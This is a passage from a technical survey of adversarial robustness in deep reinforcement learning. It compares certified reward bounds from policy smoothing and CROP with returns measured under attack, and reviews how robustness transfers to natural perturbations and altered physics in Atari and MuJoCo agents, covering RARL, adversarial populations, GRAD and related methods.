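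The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter, including filters that ruined the SAC agent's performance. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce this pattern. If the PPO agent did this, its perfect score does not show how well a useful driving policy would withstand an attack.

Even the perturbation budgets are not equivalent across agents. The limit applies to each coordinate separately for agents with discrete actions, but to the overall length of the perturbation for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. Changing each of 25 coordinates by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 0.25, five times what the limit on overall length permits. The highway SAC agent may therefore look robust partly because it faced a tighter limit.

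RoAd-RL includes no learned adversaries, and its attacks are calculated without taking the filters into account. The same was true when Mohan and other colleagues tested an ensemble of filters in 2025. An attacker who calculated the gradient through temporal smoothing could spread a perturbation over several steps so that it survived the averaging. The grid also leaves out agents trained to be robust, such as SA-PPO. Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training, black-box attacks and certified methods to the library.

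## Certified reward bounds and what attacks achieve

A certified bound holds for every attack within a stated budget, but its usefulness depends on how large that budget is and how much return the bound guarantees.

### One action or a whole episode

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported SA-DQN's action certification rate, the share of frames on which convex relaxation proves that no permitted perturbation of the observation can change the agent's action.

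This check guarantees the agent's usual return only if every frame of an episode passes. If even one frame fails, the certificate no longer bounds the return, because a different action may lead to states that the check never covered. When 97% of frames pass, an episode of 2,500 frames contains about 75 unprotected ones. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some frames matter far more than others. In Pong, the agent's move matters when the ball approaches its paddle but hardly at all when the ball moves away. They therefore bound the return of the whole episode directly and allow individual actions to change.

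This approach also works for agents with continuous actions, for which a proof that the action stays exactly the same is rarely possible.

### Policy smoothing

In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh random noise to each observation before it chooses an action. If $o_t$ is the true observation, $\epsilon_t$ the attacker's perturbation and $\delta_t$ the agent's own noise, then

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\epsilon_t+\delta_t),\qquad \delta_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

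The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the agent also trains with it. The attacker has one budget for the whole episode, which limits the $\ell_2$ norm, or ordinary length, of all its perturbations taken together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert_2^2}\ \le\ B$$

It may spread this budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter most.

Noise helps because it hides small perturbations. If the attacker moves a reading by much less than $\sigma$, the noisy readings look nearly the same with and without the attack, so the agent's behavior can't differ much on average. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this idea to prove a guarantee for image classifiers. The guarantee holds because an attack on a single image only shifts the center of a Gaussian distribution.

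That argument doesn't carry over directly to an agent, because the attacker can react during the episode. After seeing the agent's action, the attacker can infer something about the noise the agent just drew and choose the next perturbation accordingly, so the noise and perturbations over the whole episode no longer form a shifted Gaussian.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds when the attacker can react to earlier steps. They first showed that for any attacker that acts at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm. They then worked backward through the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is Gaussian, and the bound depends only on the size of the remaining perturbation, not on its direction or timing. Moving the remaining budget into a single coordinate of a single step therefore leaves the bound unchanged. Repeating this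 produces an attacker that puts its whole budget into the first coordinate of the first observation. This attacker has no earlier steps to react to, so the argument for classifiers applies.

If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack with total budget $B$

$$P(\text{success})\ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. If the budget equals the noise scale, subtracting 1 leaves 1.33, and $\Phi(1.33)$ is about 0.91. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows:

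| Success without an attack | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\sigma$ | $B=3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The guarantee depends on the ratio of the attack budget to the noise, so with twice the noise, the same guarantee covers twice the budget, provided the agent can still do its task with the extra noise.

"Success" can mean any outcome, such as a return above some threshold. Applying the formula to every threshold and adding up the results gives a bound on the mean return. In CartPole, an agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. If it lasts all 200 steps in 99% of noisy episodes, it averages at least about 182 points under any attack with $B=\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 episodes and allowed for sampling error, so their bounds hold with 95% confidence.

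The proof makes no assumptions about the environment or the policy, and no better formula exists without them. Kumar and colleagues showed this with a one-step game in which the agent wins only if the first coordinate of its noisy reading falls below a threshold. An attacker who shifts that coordinate by $B$ reduces the agent's chance of winning to exactly the bound.

### CROP's three certificates

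Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed three certificates for DQN agents. One protects single actions. It averages the network's Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest rescaled averages, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

can change the agent's action. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings the two best actions closer together, so the certified radius is largest at some intermediate noise level.

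Another certificate, from Wu and colleagues, treats the whole episode as one function of the noise and gives lower bounds on the mean return and on any percentile of the return. For a budget of $\epsilon$ per step and an episode of $H$ steps, the total budget is $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. The mean bound subtracts $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ times the range of possible returns, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale. In Pong, where the range is 42 points, an agent that always wins 21 to 0 has a certified mean of only about −12.5 when the total budget equals $\sigma$. The percentile bound is much tighter. At the same budget, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile without an attack, which for this agent is still 21. Their proof covers perturbations fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same percentile formula for an attacker that adapts during the episode.

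CROP's remaining certificate uses a search tree and requires a deterministic game. At each state, the program calculates how large a perturbation must be to make the second-best action possible, then the third-best, and so on. It then follows every action possible within a given perturbation budget to the end of the game, and the lowest return it finds is the bound. Two possible actions at each of 20 frames already give more than a million paths. The program limits the search by reusing results and pruning branches, but on Pong it certified a useful return only for small budgets.

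Kumar and colleagues note that an agent could be trivially robust in a deterministic game by memorizing a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. They therefore used versions of the Atari games that randomly repeat the agent's moves.

### Certified and attacked returns side by side

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a version of Pong that ends after one point. Their attack saved its budget for steps where a wrong action would do the most harm, according to the agent's own Q-values. On CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agents' certified returns were higher than what undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents earned far more under attack than the certificate guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

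Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with PGD attacks on agents from nine training methods. The attacked return never fell below the certified one. For some agents, the bound computed with the search tree equaled the attacked return over a wide range of budgets, so the attack had found the worst case. At very small budgets, the two are equal simply because no action can change, and both match the nominal return. Some agents with the same return under PGD had very different certificates.

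*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) retested both kinds of smoothing on agents trained without noise and introduced two agents that train with it. S-PPO collects its training episodes with a smoothed policy, which feeds several noisy copies of each observation through the network and takes the median output. S-DQN places a denoising network in front of a trained DQN. The denoiser learns to restore the original image and preserve the correct Q-values. At test time, S-DQN takes the action chosen most often across noisy copies of the observation.

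The next table gives the robots' nominal return, certified return and lowest return under four attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The certificate allows an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.01 per step, and the attacks may change each coordinate by up to 0.075.

| Agent | Walker2d, nominal | Certified | Attacked | Hopper, nominal | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, noise added after training | 3,582 | 657 | 401 | 3,211 | 895 | 707 |
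| SA-PPO, noise added after training | 4,290 | 1,839 | 717 | 2,354 | 1,212 | 1,059 |
| S-PPO | 4,552 | 2,189 | 944 | 3,583 | 1,206 | 995 |
| S-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty | 4,566 | 4,420 | 4,026 | 2,894 | 2,661 | 1,523 |

For the Atari agents below, the certificate covers an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of up to 0.002 per frame. The attack, a version of PGD designed for smoothed agents, can change each pixel by up to 0.01.

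| Agent | Freeway, nominal | Certified | Attacked | RoadRunner, nominal | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, noise added after training | 22.2 | 20 | 22.2 | 18,520 | 15,197 | 14,240 |
| RADIAL, noise added after training | 22.2 | 20 | 22.2 | 13,420 | 5,497 | 11,260 |
| S-DQN | 34.0 | 30 | 33.0 | 47,480 | 25,097 | 23,320 |

All eight robot agents earned less under attack than their certified return, and so did two of the Atari agents on RoadRunner. These results don't disprove the certificates, because the attackers had much larger budgets than the certificates cover.

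### Converting the budgets

A Hopper observation has 11 coordinates. An attacker who changes each by 0.075 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.075\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.25, which is 25 times the certified 0.01. Over an episode of 1,000 steps the total reaches

$$0.075\times\sqrt{11\times 1000}\approx 7.9$$

while the certificate covers a total of 0.32. The agent's noise scale was 0.2, so the attack budget is about 39 times the noise, and the smoothing formula guarantees almost nothing beyond three times the noise. To bring 7.9 down to three noise scales, the agent would need noise of about 2.6. Its readings have a standard deviation of about 1 after normalization, so that much noise would drown them out.

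The mismatch is larger for images. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 Atari screen by one brightness level (1/255) gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.33. The largest budget for which Sun and colleagues report Atari certificates is 0.005 per frame, enough to change a single pixel by one level. Even if the attacker used its whole budget for 2,500 frames on one frame, it could change every pixel by only about three quarters of a level.

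The conversion also makes the guarantee looser than necessary. An attacker with a limit on each coordinate must spread its perturbation over the episode, but the certificate with the converted budget also covers attackers who put all of it into one decisive step. A bound that used the per-step limit could in principle be higher.

### Other reasons for the gap

A gap would remain even if the budgets matched. The smoothing formula allows for an environment in which one early error ruins everything that follows, but in most tasks the agent can recover. Kumar and colleagues found that this made the certificate useless for a full game of Pong. A mistake on one point barely affects the next, but the formula allows for the possibility that it could make the agent lose the entire game. A full game lasts at least 21 points, so an attack of constant strength needs at least $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6,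 times the total budget it needs for a one-point game, yet the agent tolerates no more noise than it does in the shorter game.

Sampling error can make a certificate too low or too high. S-DQN's action certificate uses 100 noisy copies of each frame. Even if the agent chooses the same action for all 100, the allowance for sampling error limits the radius to about 1.16 times the noise scale. On Pong, S-DQN built on a RADIAL agent had an average radius of 0.104, close to the limit of 0.116. More copies would probably raise the average radius.

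CROP's action certificate also depends on the range of the network's Q-values, which Wu and colleagues estimated from sampled states. If the estimate misses extreme values, the certified radius is too large. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the two best actions have average values of 3 and −3. The certified radius is 0.086 if the Q-values range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if the true range is −10 to 10.

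Some of Sun and colleagues' own return bounds have a similar problem. On RoadRunner, a budget of 0.004 per frame totals four times the noise scale over an episode, so the certified median is the return that only about one noisy episode in 48,000 falls below. They sampled 1,000 episodes, too few to locate that value, so the reported bound of 14,163 for S-DQN built on RADIAL is in effect the lowest return in the sample. The RoadRunner bounds at 0.002, including those in the table, don't have this problem.

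The certified and attacked returns also describe slightly different agents. The return certificates apply to an agent that draws noise once per step, whereas the attacked agents took a vote or a median over several draws. The certificates bound the median return, while the attack results are mean returns.

Weak attacks also widen the gap between the certified bound and the measured reward, because they overstate how much reward an agent can keep. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient without the agent's noise, so its perturbation may stop working once the agent adds that noise. Sun and colleagues' version draws new noise at every gradient step. With perturbations limited to 0.05 per pixel, ordinary PGD left S-DQN with 32.0 points on Freeway and 17,740 on RoadRunner, while the new version left it with 6.6 and 0. Adding noise to the attacks made little difference for S-PPO, but Sun and colleagues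 report that comparison only for the version without SA-PPO's penalty. The version with the penalty, which kept 4,026 points on Walker2d, therefore still needs to be tested with attacks designed for it.

### What smoothing costs without an attack

Adding noise to an agent trained without it can destroy its performance. The table compares nominal returns at a noise scale of 0.1 on Pong and Freeway and 0.05 on RoadRunner.

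| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 |
| DQN, noise added after training | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 |
| S-DQN | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 |
| RADIAL, noise added after training | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 21.0 | 33.0 | 39,380 |

The Pong comparison puts CROP at a disadvantage because it uses more noise than the scale of 0.01 to 0.03 that Wu and colleagues recommend for that game. Less noise would presumably preserve more of the score, but it would shrink the certified budget in proportion.

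In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road, and an agent that always moves forward scores points without looking at the traffic. All four agents with noise added after training averaged exactly 22.2 points, which suggests that the noise reduced them all to this behavior. If so, RADIAL and SA-DQN were certified at 20 points mostly because they made little use of the screen.

S-DQN avoids most of the loss at these noise levels, but not at higher ones. On RoadRunner, raising the noise scale from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered its nominal return from 47,480 to 39,200 and raised its return under an attack of 0.02 per pixel from 3,460 to 11,160. Raising the noise scale further to 0.15 cut the nominal return to 16,860 and left the return under attack at 11,160.

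Training with noise did little harm to the robots' performance without an attack. S-PPO's nominal return was 6% higher than ordinary PPO's on Walker2d, 8% higher on Hopper and 42% higher on Humanoid, but 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 8% lower on Ant. S-PPO was not robust everywhere its nominal return was high. On Humanoid, it earned 6,956 points without an attack and 265 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues developed both agents and ran all these tests themselves.

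### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds how much return an agent can lose, based on an upper limit on how sharply its network responds to changes in the input. The limit depends on the size of the network's weights, so setting weights to zero can never raise it. According to the paper, the resulting bound can be loose in practice. A tight bound also doesn't guarantee a high return, since a network with every weight set to zero would have the tightest bound.

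Other recent work looks for better return bounds for smoothed agents. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return by solving an optimization problem instead of adding up success probabilities over thresholds. It considers every way of changing the distribution of episodes by up to a certain amount, which includes every permitted attack, and finds the lowest mean return among them. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this method to users who care about bad outcomes more than the average. They replace the mean return with

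$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

where $R$ is the return of an episode. If an agent earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but at $\beta=-0.4$ this measure is only 1.7.

Li and colleagues certified agents on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, but Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a total $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker who acts throughout the episode can't lower the guarantee any further. The noise scale limits these certificates more than that assumption does. On Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues calculated bounds for budgets up to 1 with a noise scale of 0.05. At a budget of 0.3, a success probability of 0.99 falls to a guaranteed probability of about 0.0001, so over most of that range no certificate of this kind can guarantee much more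 than the lowest possible return.

These tasks are also simpler than those of 2024, when Sun and colleagues' certificates covered total budgets of 0.32 over 1,000 steps of Walker2d and 0.25 over 2,500 frames of Pong and Freeway. On CartPole, Kumar and colleagues had already obtained useful bounds in 2021 with noise scales up to 0.8, four times what Li and colleagues used, so Kumar and colleagues' certificates probably cover larger budgets there. Li and colleagues ran no attacks, so the gap between their bounds and actual returns under attack is unknown.

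The main experimental finding is that agents trained with a negative $\beta$ generally had higher certified returns than agents trained to maximize the mean, especially at larger budgets, even when the certificate was for the mean. On Lunar Lander the bounds rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the maintenance problem, where the best policy repairs a machine once its wear passes a threshold. A cautious agent sets that threshold lower, so a small error in the wear reading is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too cautious repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the cost of those repairs outweighs the protection.

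## Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of perturbation

A robustness certificate covers one kind of perturbation up to a set size, and most experiments attack an agent with the kind it trained against. After deployment, the agent may face other kinds. A robot trained to withstand false joint readings may have to carry a heavier load, and an agent trained to withstand pixel noise may see a dimmer screen.

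### When theory predicts transfer

Theory predicts transfer when the new perturbations are a subset of the old ones. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $\nu$. If every perturbation in a set $A$ also belongs to a set $B$, then for any fixed policy

$$\min_{\nu\in A}J(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu\in B}J(\pi,\nu)$$

because removing options can't lower a minimum. An agent with a high worst-case return over $B$ is therefore at least as safe over $A$. For perturbations outside $B$, the inequality predicts nothing.

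Different kinds of perturbation can overlap in this sense. If an agent without memory takes action $\mu(s)$ in state $s$, showing it $\hat s$ instead has the same effect as adding a disturbance $d$ to its action:

$$d=\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s),\qquad |d|\le K\epsilon$$

If the action changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the observation, an agent that withstands every action disturbance up to $K\epsilon$ also withstands every observation error up to $\epsilon$. With $K=2$ and $\epsilon=0.075$, withstanding action disturbances of up to 0.15 is enough.

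Conversely, robustness to false observations does not imply robustness to disturbed actions. An agent that ignores its observations has $K=0$, so false readings can't affect it, but an adversary that interferes with its motors can still make it fall. Smoothness penalties such as SA-PPO's lower $K$, which shrinks the set of actions a false reading can trigger, but this gives no reason to expect protection against disturbed actions.

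Action disturbances can also imitate some changes in the dynamics. Suppose a cart of mass 1 accelerates in proportion to the force $a$ from its motor, which can range from −1 to 1. If the mass rises to 1.25, the acceleration falls to $0.8a$, as if an adversary had subtracted $0.2a$ from the force. An adversary that can add or subtract up to 0.25 can imitate any mass between 0.8 and about 1.33. It can't imitate a mass of 0.5, because that would require changing the force by up to 1. It also can't imitate a side wind, because the motor doesn't push sideways.

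### Natural-looking changes to Atari screens

Shifting a whole Atari screen by one pixel changes the brightness at the edges of objects by far more than 1/255, so the certificates of agents trained with that perturbation budget don't cover it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six such changes: brightness and contrast, compression artifacts, a slight change of perspective, blur, rotation and shifting. Each transformed every frame in the same way and required no knowledge of the agent.

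Korkmaz measured the damage by the normalized impact

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

which is 0 if the agent loses nothing and 1 if it falls to the game's lowest score. On undefended agents, the changes did about as much damage as a gradient attack, and sometimes more. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees left the agent with 2 points, compared with 15 under the attack. In JamesBond, altered brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91 and the attack 0.45. The attack looks for the smallest change that switches the agent's action at each step, so it was not the strongest available.

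The next table compares undefended agents with two defenses, RADIAL and SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN. Each figure is the average impact over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist, undefended | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong, undefended | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
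| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shifting | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Robustness to small pixel noise did not carry over to other kinds of perturbation, except for SA-DDQN under blur in BankHeist. Korkmaz goes further and concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents than adversarial training, but these figures don't support that. The undefended agent's largest advantage is 0.038, for compression artifacts in Pong, while SA-DDQN's advantage under blur in BankHeist is 0.98. Most of the perturbations ruined every agent's performance, so the table doesn't show which agents are more robust.

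Korkmaz found better evidence for that conclusion by varying the strength of each change. Brightening the screen by 3.1 to 20 units made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected an ordinary agent. If the units are levels on the usual 256-level scale, as the other settings suggest, the collapse began at about three times the 1/255 limit commonly used in training. Here, training an agent to resist one perturbation seems to have made it more vulnerable to another.

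That result may not hold for every game. In 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, a RADIAL agent trained at 1/255 kept 91% of its RoadRunner return under attacks with a budget of 3/255. That budget also lets an attacker brighten every pixel by three levels, so either the collapse depends on the game and the agent, or the gradient attacks missed a simple change that would have done more damage.

Korkmaz attributes the failures to spatial frequency, or how finely a pattern varies across an image. Gradient attacks mostly add fine detail, whereas changes in brightness and perspective mainly alter the broad pattern, so training against one need not help with the other. SA-DDQN's result under blur fits this explanation, because an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail loses little when blur removes it. RADIAL's result is harder to explain this way, since it also trains against small pixel changes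 but failed badly under the same blur.

### Disturbing forces as a substitute for modeling errors

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains agents against one kind of disturbance to prepare them for others. Its method, RARL, treats errors in a simulator as unexpected forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force on the robot's feet opposing its motion. An agent that can cope with harmful forces might therefore also cope with a floor or a body that differs from the simulated one.

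The adversary in RARL pushes on Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, or HalfCheetah's torso and feet, so it can apply forces that the robot's own motors can't produce. RARL trains the agent and the adversary in alternation. ATLA later used the same scheme with an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per method and task, then changed the torso mass and friction, which had stayed constant during training. For most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL agents scored higher than ordinary ones. They also did better against new adversaries trained to push the finished agents. Without disturbances, the best RARL agents scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best ordinary agents. On Hopper and Swimmer, they scored about 1% lower.

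These gains depend on a suitable adversary. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that robust methods generally assume the designer has specified the right set of disturbances, and proposes a method for cases where the adversary can choose unrealistically hard ones.

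Alternating training can also fail to settle on a good solution. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* both cite evidence of instability even in linear-quadratic control, a basic class of problems with linear system equations and a quadratic objective.

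### One adversary or several

An agent may learn to beat only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary creates wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there. It still leans when the wind stops, so it may fall, and a wind from the south makes a fall more likely.

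To fix this, they train several adversaries from different random starting points and pick one at random for each episode. If the agent overfits to one adversary, another can exploit that. The adversaries add as much as 0.25 to each of the robot's actions, which range from −1 to 1.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by pairing agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with a single adversary did well against that adversary but very poorly against the others, although all the adversaries obeyed the same limits. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against nearly all the adversaries from other runs. Those adversaries could have been weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the agents with altered physics.

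One set of tests varied the torso mass and the overall friction, and another gave different body parts high or low friction. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. The last column shows results for domain randomization, which trains the agent on masses and friction values drawn at random from the ranges in the first set of tests.

| Task and change | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
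|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, uneven friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

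The uneven-friction test is fairer because Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings using the mass-and-friction results. On this test, training with three adversaries more than tripled the return on Hopper, while training with one roughly doubled it. On Ant, extra adversaries added almost nothing. Training against disturbed actions can therefore help with altered physics, but the benefit varies greatly between robots.

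On Hopper, the return under uneven friction rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined from three to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary gets too little training when there are many, but they did not test this.

Vinitsky and colleagues' single adversary helped less than the one in RARL, and they suggest that RARL's hand-picked forces explain the difference. This fits the theory, because forces on the feet can imitate changes in friction more closely than disturbances to joint commands can. They also concede that their adversaries may be unable to reproduce the physical changes in the tests at all.

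Training directly on the changes of interest, as domain randomization does, isn't always reliable either. In Vinitsky and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, domain randomization earned 32% less than training with no adversary, even on the range of conditions it had trained on. The agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method.

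An agent can also overfit to the strength of an attack, as the HalfCheetah agents in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* did when they trained at one constant strength. Their weakness under much milder attacks seems to contradict the subset inequality, since a larger budget normally includes smaller perturbations. But the training attack always used its full strength:

$$x'=x-\eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

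Here $x$ is the true observation, $g$ is the gradient of the agent's estimated return with respect to $x$, and $\eta$ is the perturbation strength. Every perturbation had length $\eta$, so the agent never trained on smaller ones and could learn to compensate for errors of that size, as the robot learned to lean into the wind.

### Perturbations that change slowly

The usual attack budget lets an adversary push a reading all the way up at one step and all the way down at the next. Real disturbances, such as wind, tend to persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limited how quickly the perturbation $p_t$ can change:

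$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

The limit $\bar\epsilon$ on how much the perturbation can change per step is usually set to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so an attacker needs ten steps to reverse a full-strength perturbation. At $\bar\epsilon=2\epsilon$, this limit has no effect.

Every attack that obeys both limits also obeys the ordinary one, so restricting attackers to slow perturbations can't lower an agent's worst-case return. Yet WocaR-PPO, the PPO version of WocaR-RL, had its lowest measured return when $\bar\epsilon$ was 0.02, and its return rose as Liang and colleagues loosened that limit. The attackers with looser limits must therefore have missed some of the harmful attacks available to them.

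Liang and colleagues offer two explanations: a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and a smaller set of options makes a harmful attack easier to find. The result is therefore better seen as further evidence that tests with earlier attacks overestimated the agent's robustness than as a failure of transfer.

Their defense, GRAD, treats training as a game between an agent and an adversary. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. GRAD keeps a growing collection of policies for each player and repeats these steps:

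1. Play every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Find the equilibrium of this smaller game, which gives each player a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with those probabilities and add it to the collection.
4. Train a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way and add it too.

ATLA trains each player only against the latest version of the other, so the two can keep cycling through the same strategies. In the wind example, the robot could learn to lean north, the adversary could switch to a south wind, the robot could learn to lean south, and so on. GRAD keeps the old adversaries, so a new agent has to handle winds from both directions.

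Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD approaches an equilibrium in finite problems with a fixed number of actions. Such problems have finitely many deterministic policies, and each round adds a new one until GRAD is close to an equilibrium. In the worst case, GRAD must add them all, which would take far too long in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover robots with continuous actions.

In tests on five robots, GRAD's average return under slow observation attacks was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier defense. The next table shows a variant in which the limit on change applies to the average of the last ten perturbations.

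| Defense | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD led by 5% on HalfCheetah and by 36% on Humanoid. But on the first four robots, the returns of PA-ATLA, an earlier defense, were only 4% to 10% lower than those Sun and colleagues had measured in 2021 under PA-AD, with no limit on how fast the perturbation changed.

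GRAD also trained for longer than the ATLA agents. It trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 million to 10 million. Liang and colleagues included a version of PA-ATLA trained against slow attacks, so GRAD's advantage doesn't come only from having trained against them. It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the extra training.

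### Disturbed actions, mixed attacks and altered physics

Liang and colleagues also tested GRAD against attacks on actions and against mixed attacks, which alter observations and actions at the same step. On Humanoid, GRAD beat the other methods by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under slow ones. Under slow mixed attacks, it led by at least 10% on every robot. But they trained a separate GRAD agent for each kind of attack, so the results show that the training method works against several kinds. They don't show whether an agent trained against one kind is robust to another.

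Two of the GRAD tests involved a new kind of disturbance. In one, random actions replaced up to 20% of the agent's chosen actions. GRAD agents trained against small, deliberate changes to their actions did better than two methods designed for unreliable actions.

The other test altered the robots' bodies. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of RNAC, a robust algorithm designed for errors in the dynamics. The table gives the return with the normal body, then with the altered one.

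| Robot and change | RNAC, version 1 | RNAC, version 2 | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, leg joint stiffness | 3,502 → 2,359 | 3,254 → 2,289 | 3,482 → 2,692 |
| Walker2d, foot joint stiffness | 4,322 → 4,078 | 4,248 → 4,129 | 4,359 → 4,204 |
| HalfCheetah, back motor range | 5,524 → 768 | 5,569 → 1,143 | 6,047 → 1,369 |

GRAD did best on all three altered robots, although on Walker2d its lead was smaller than the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah it still lost 77% of its return. The comparison has no undefended agent, so it doesn't show whether either kind of robust training helped there.

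Robust algorithms also struggled with many of the disturbances in the broader benchmarks from Gu et al. (2025) and Chen et al. (2026).

### Choosing a policy after deployment

All these defenses fix the agent's strategy before deployment. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called PROTECTED that instead prepares several policies and lets the agent choose among them as it learns how well each works. When attacks are weak or absent, the agent can then avoid the caution that the strongest attack would require.

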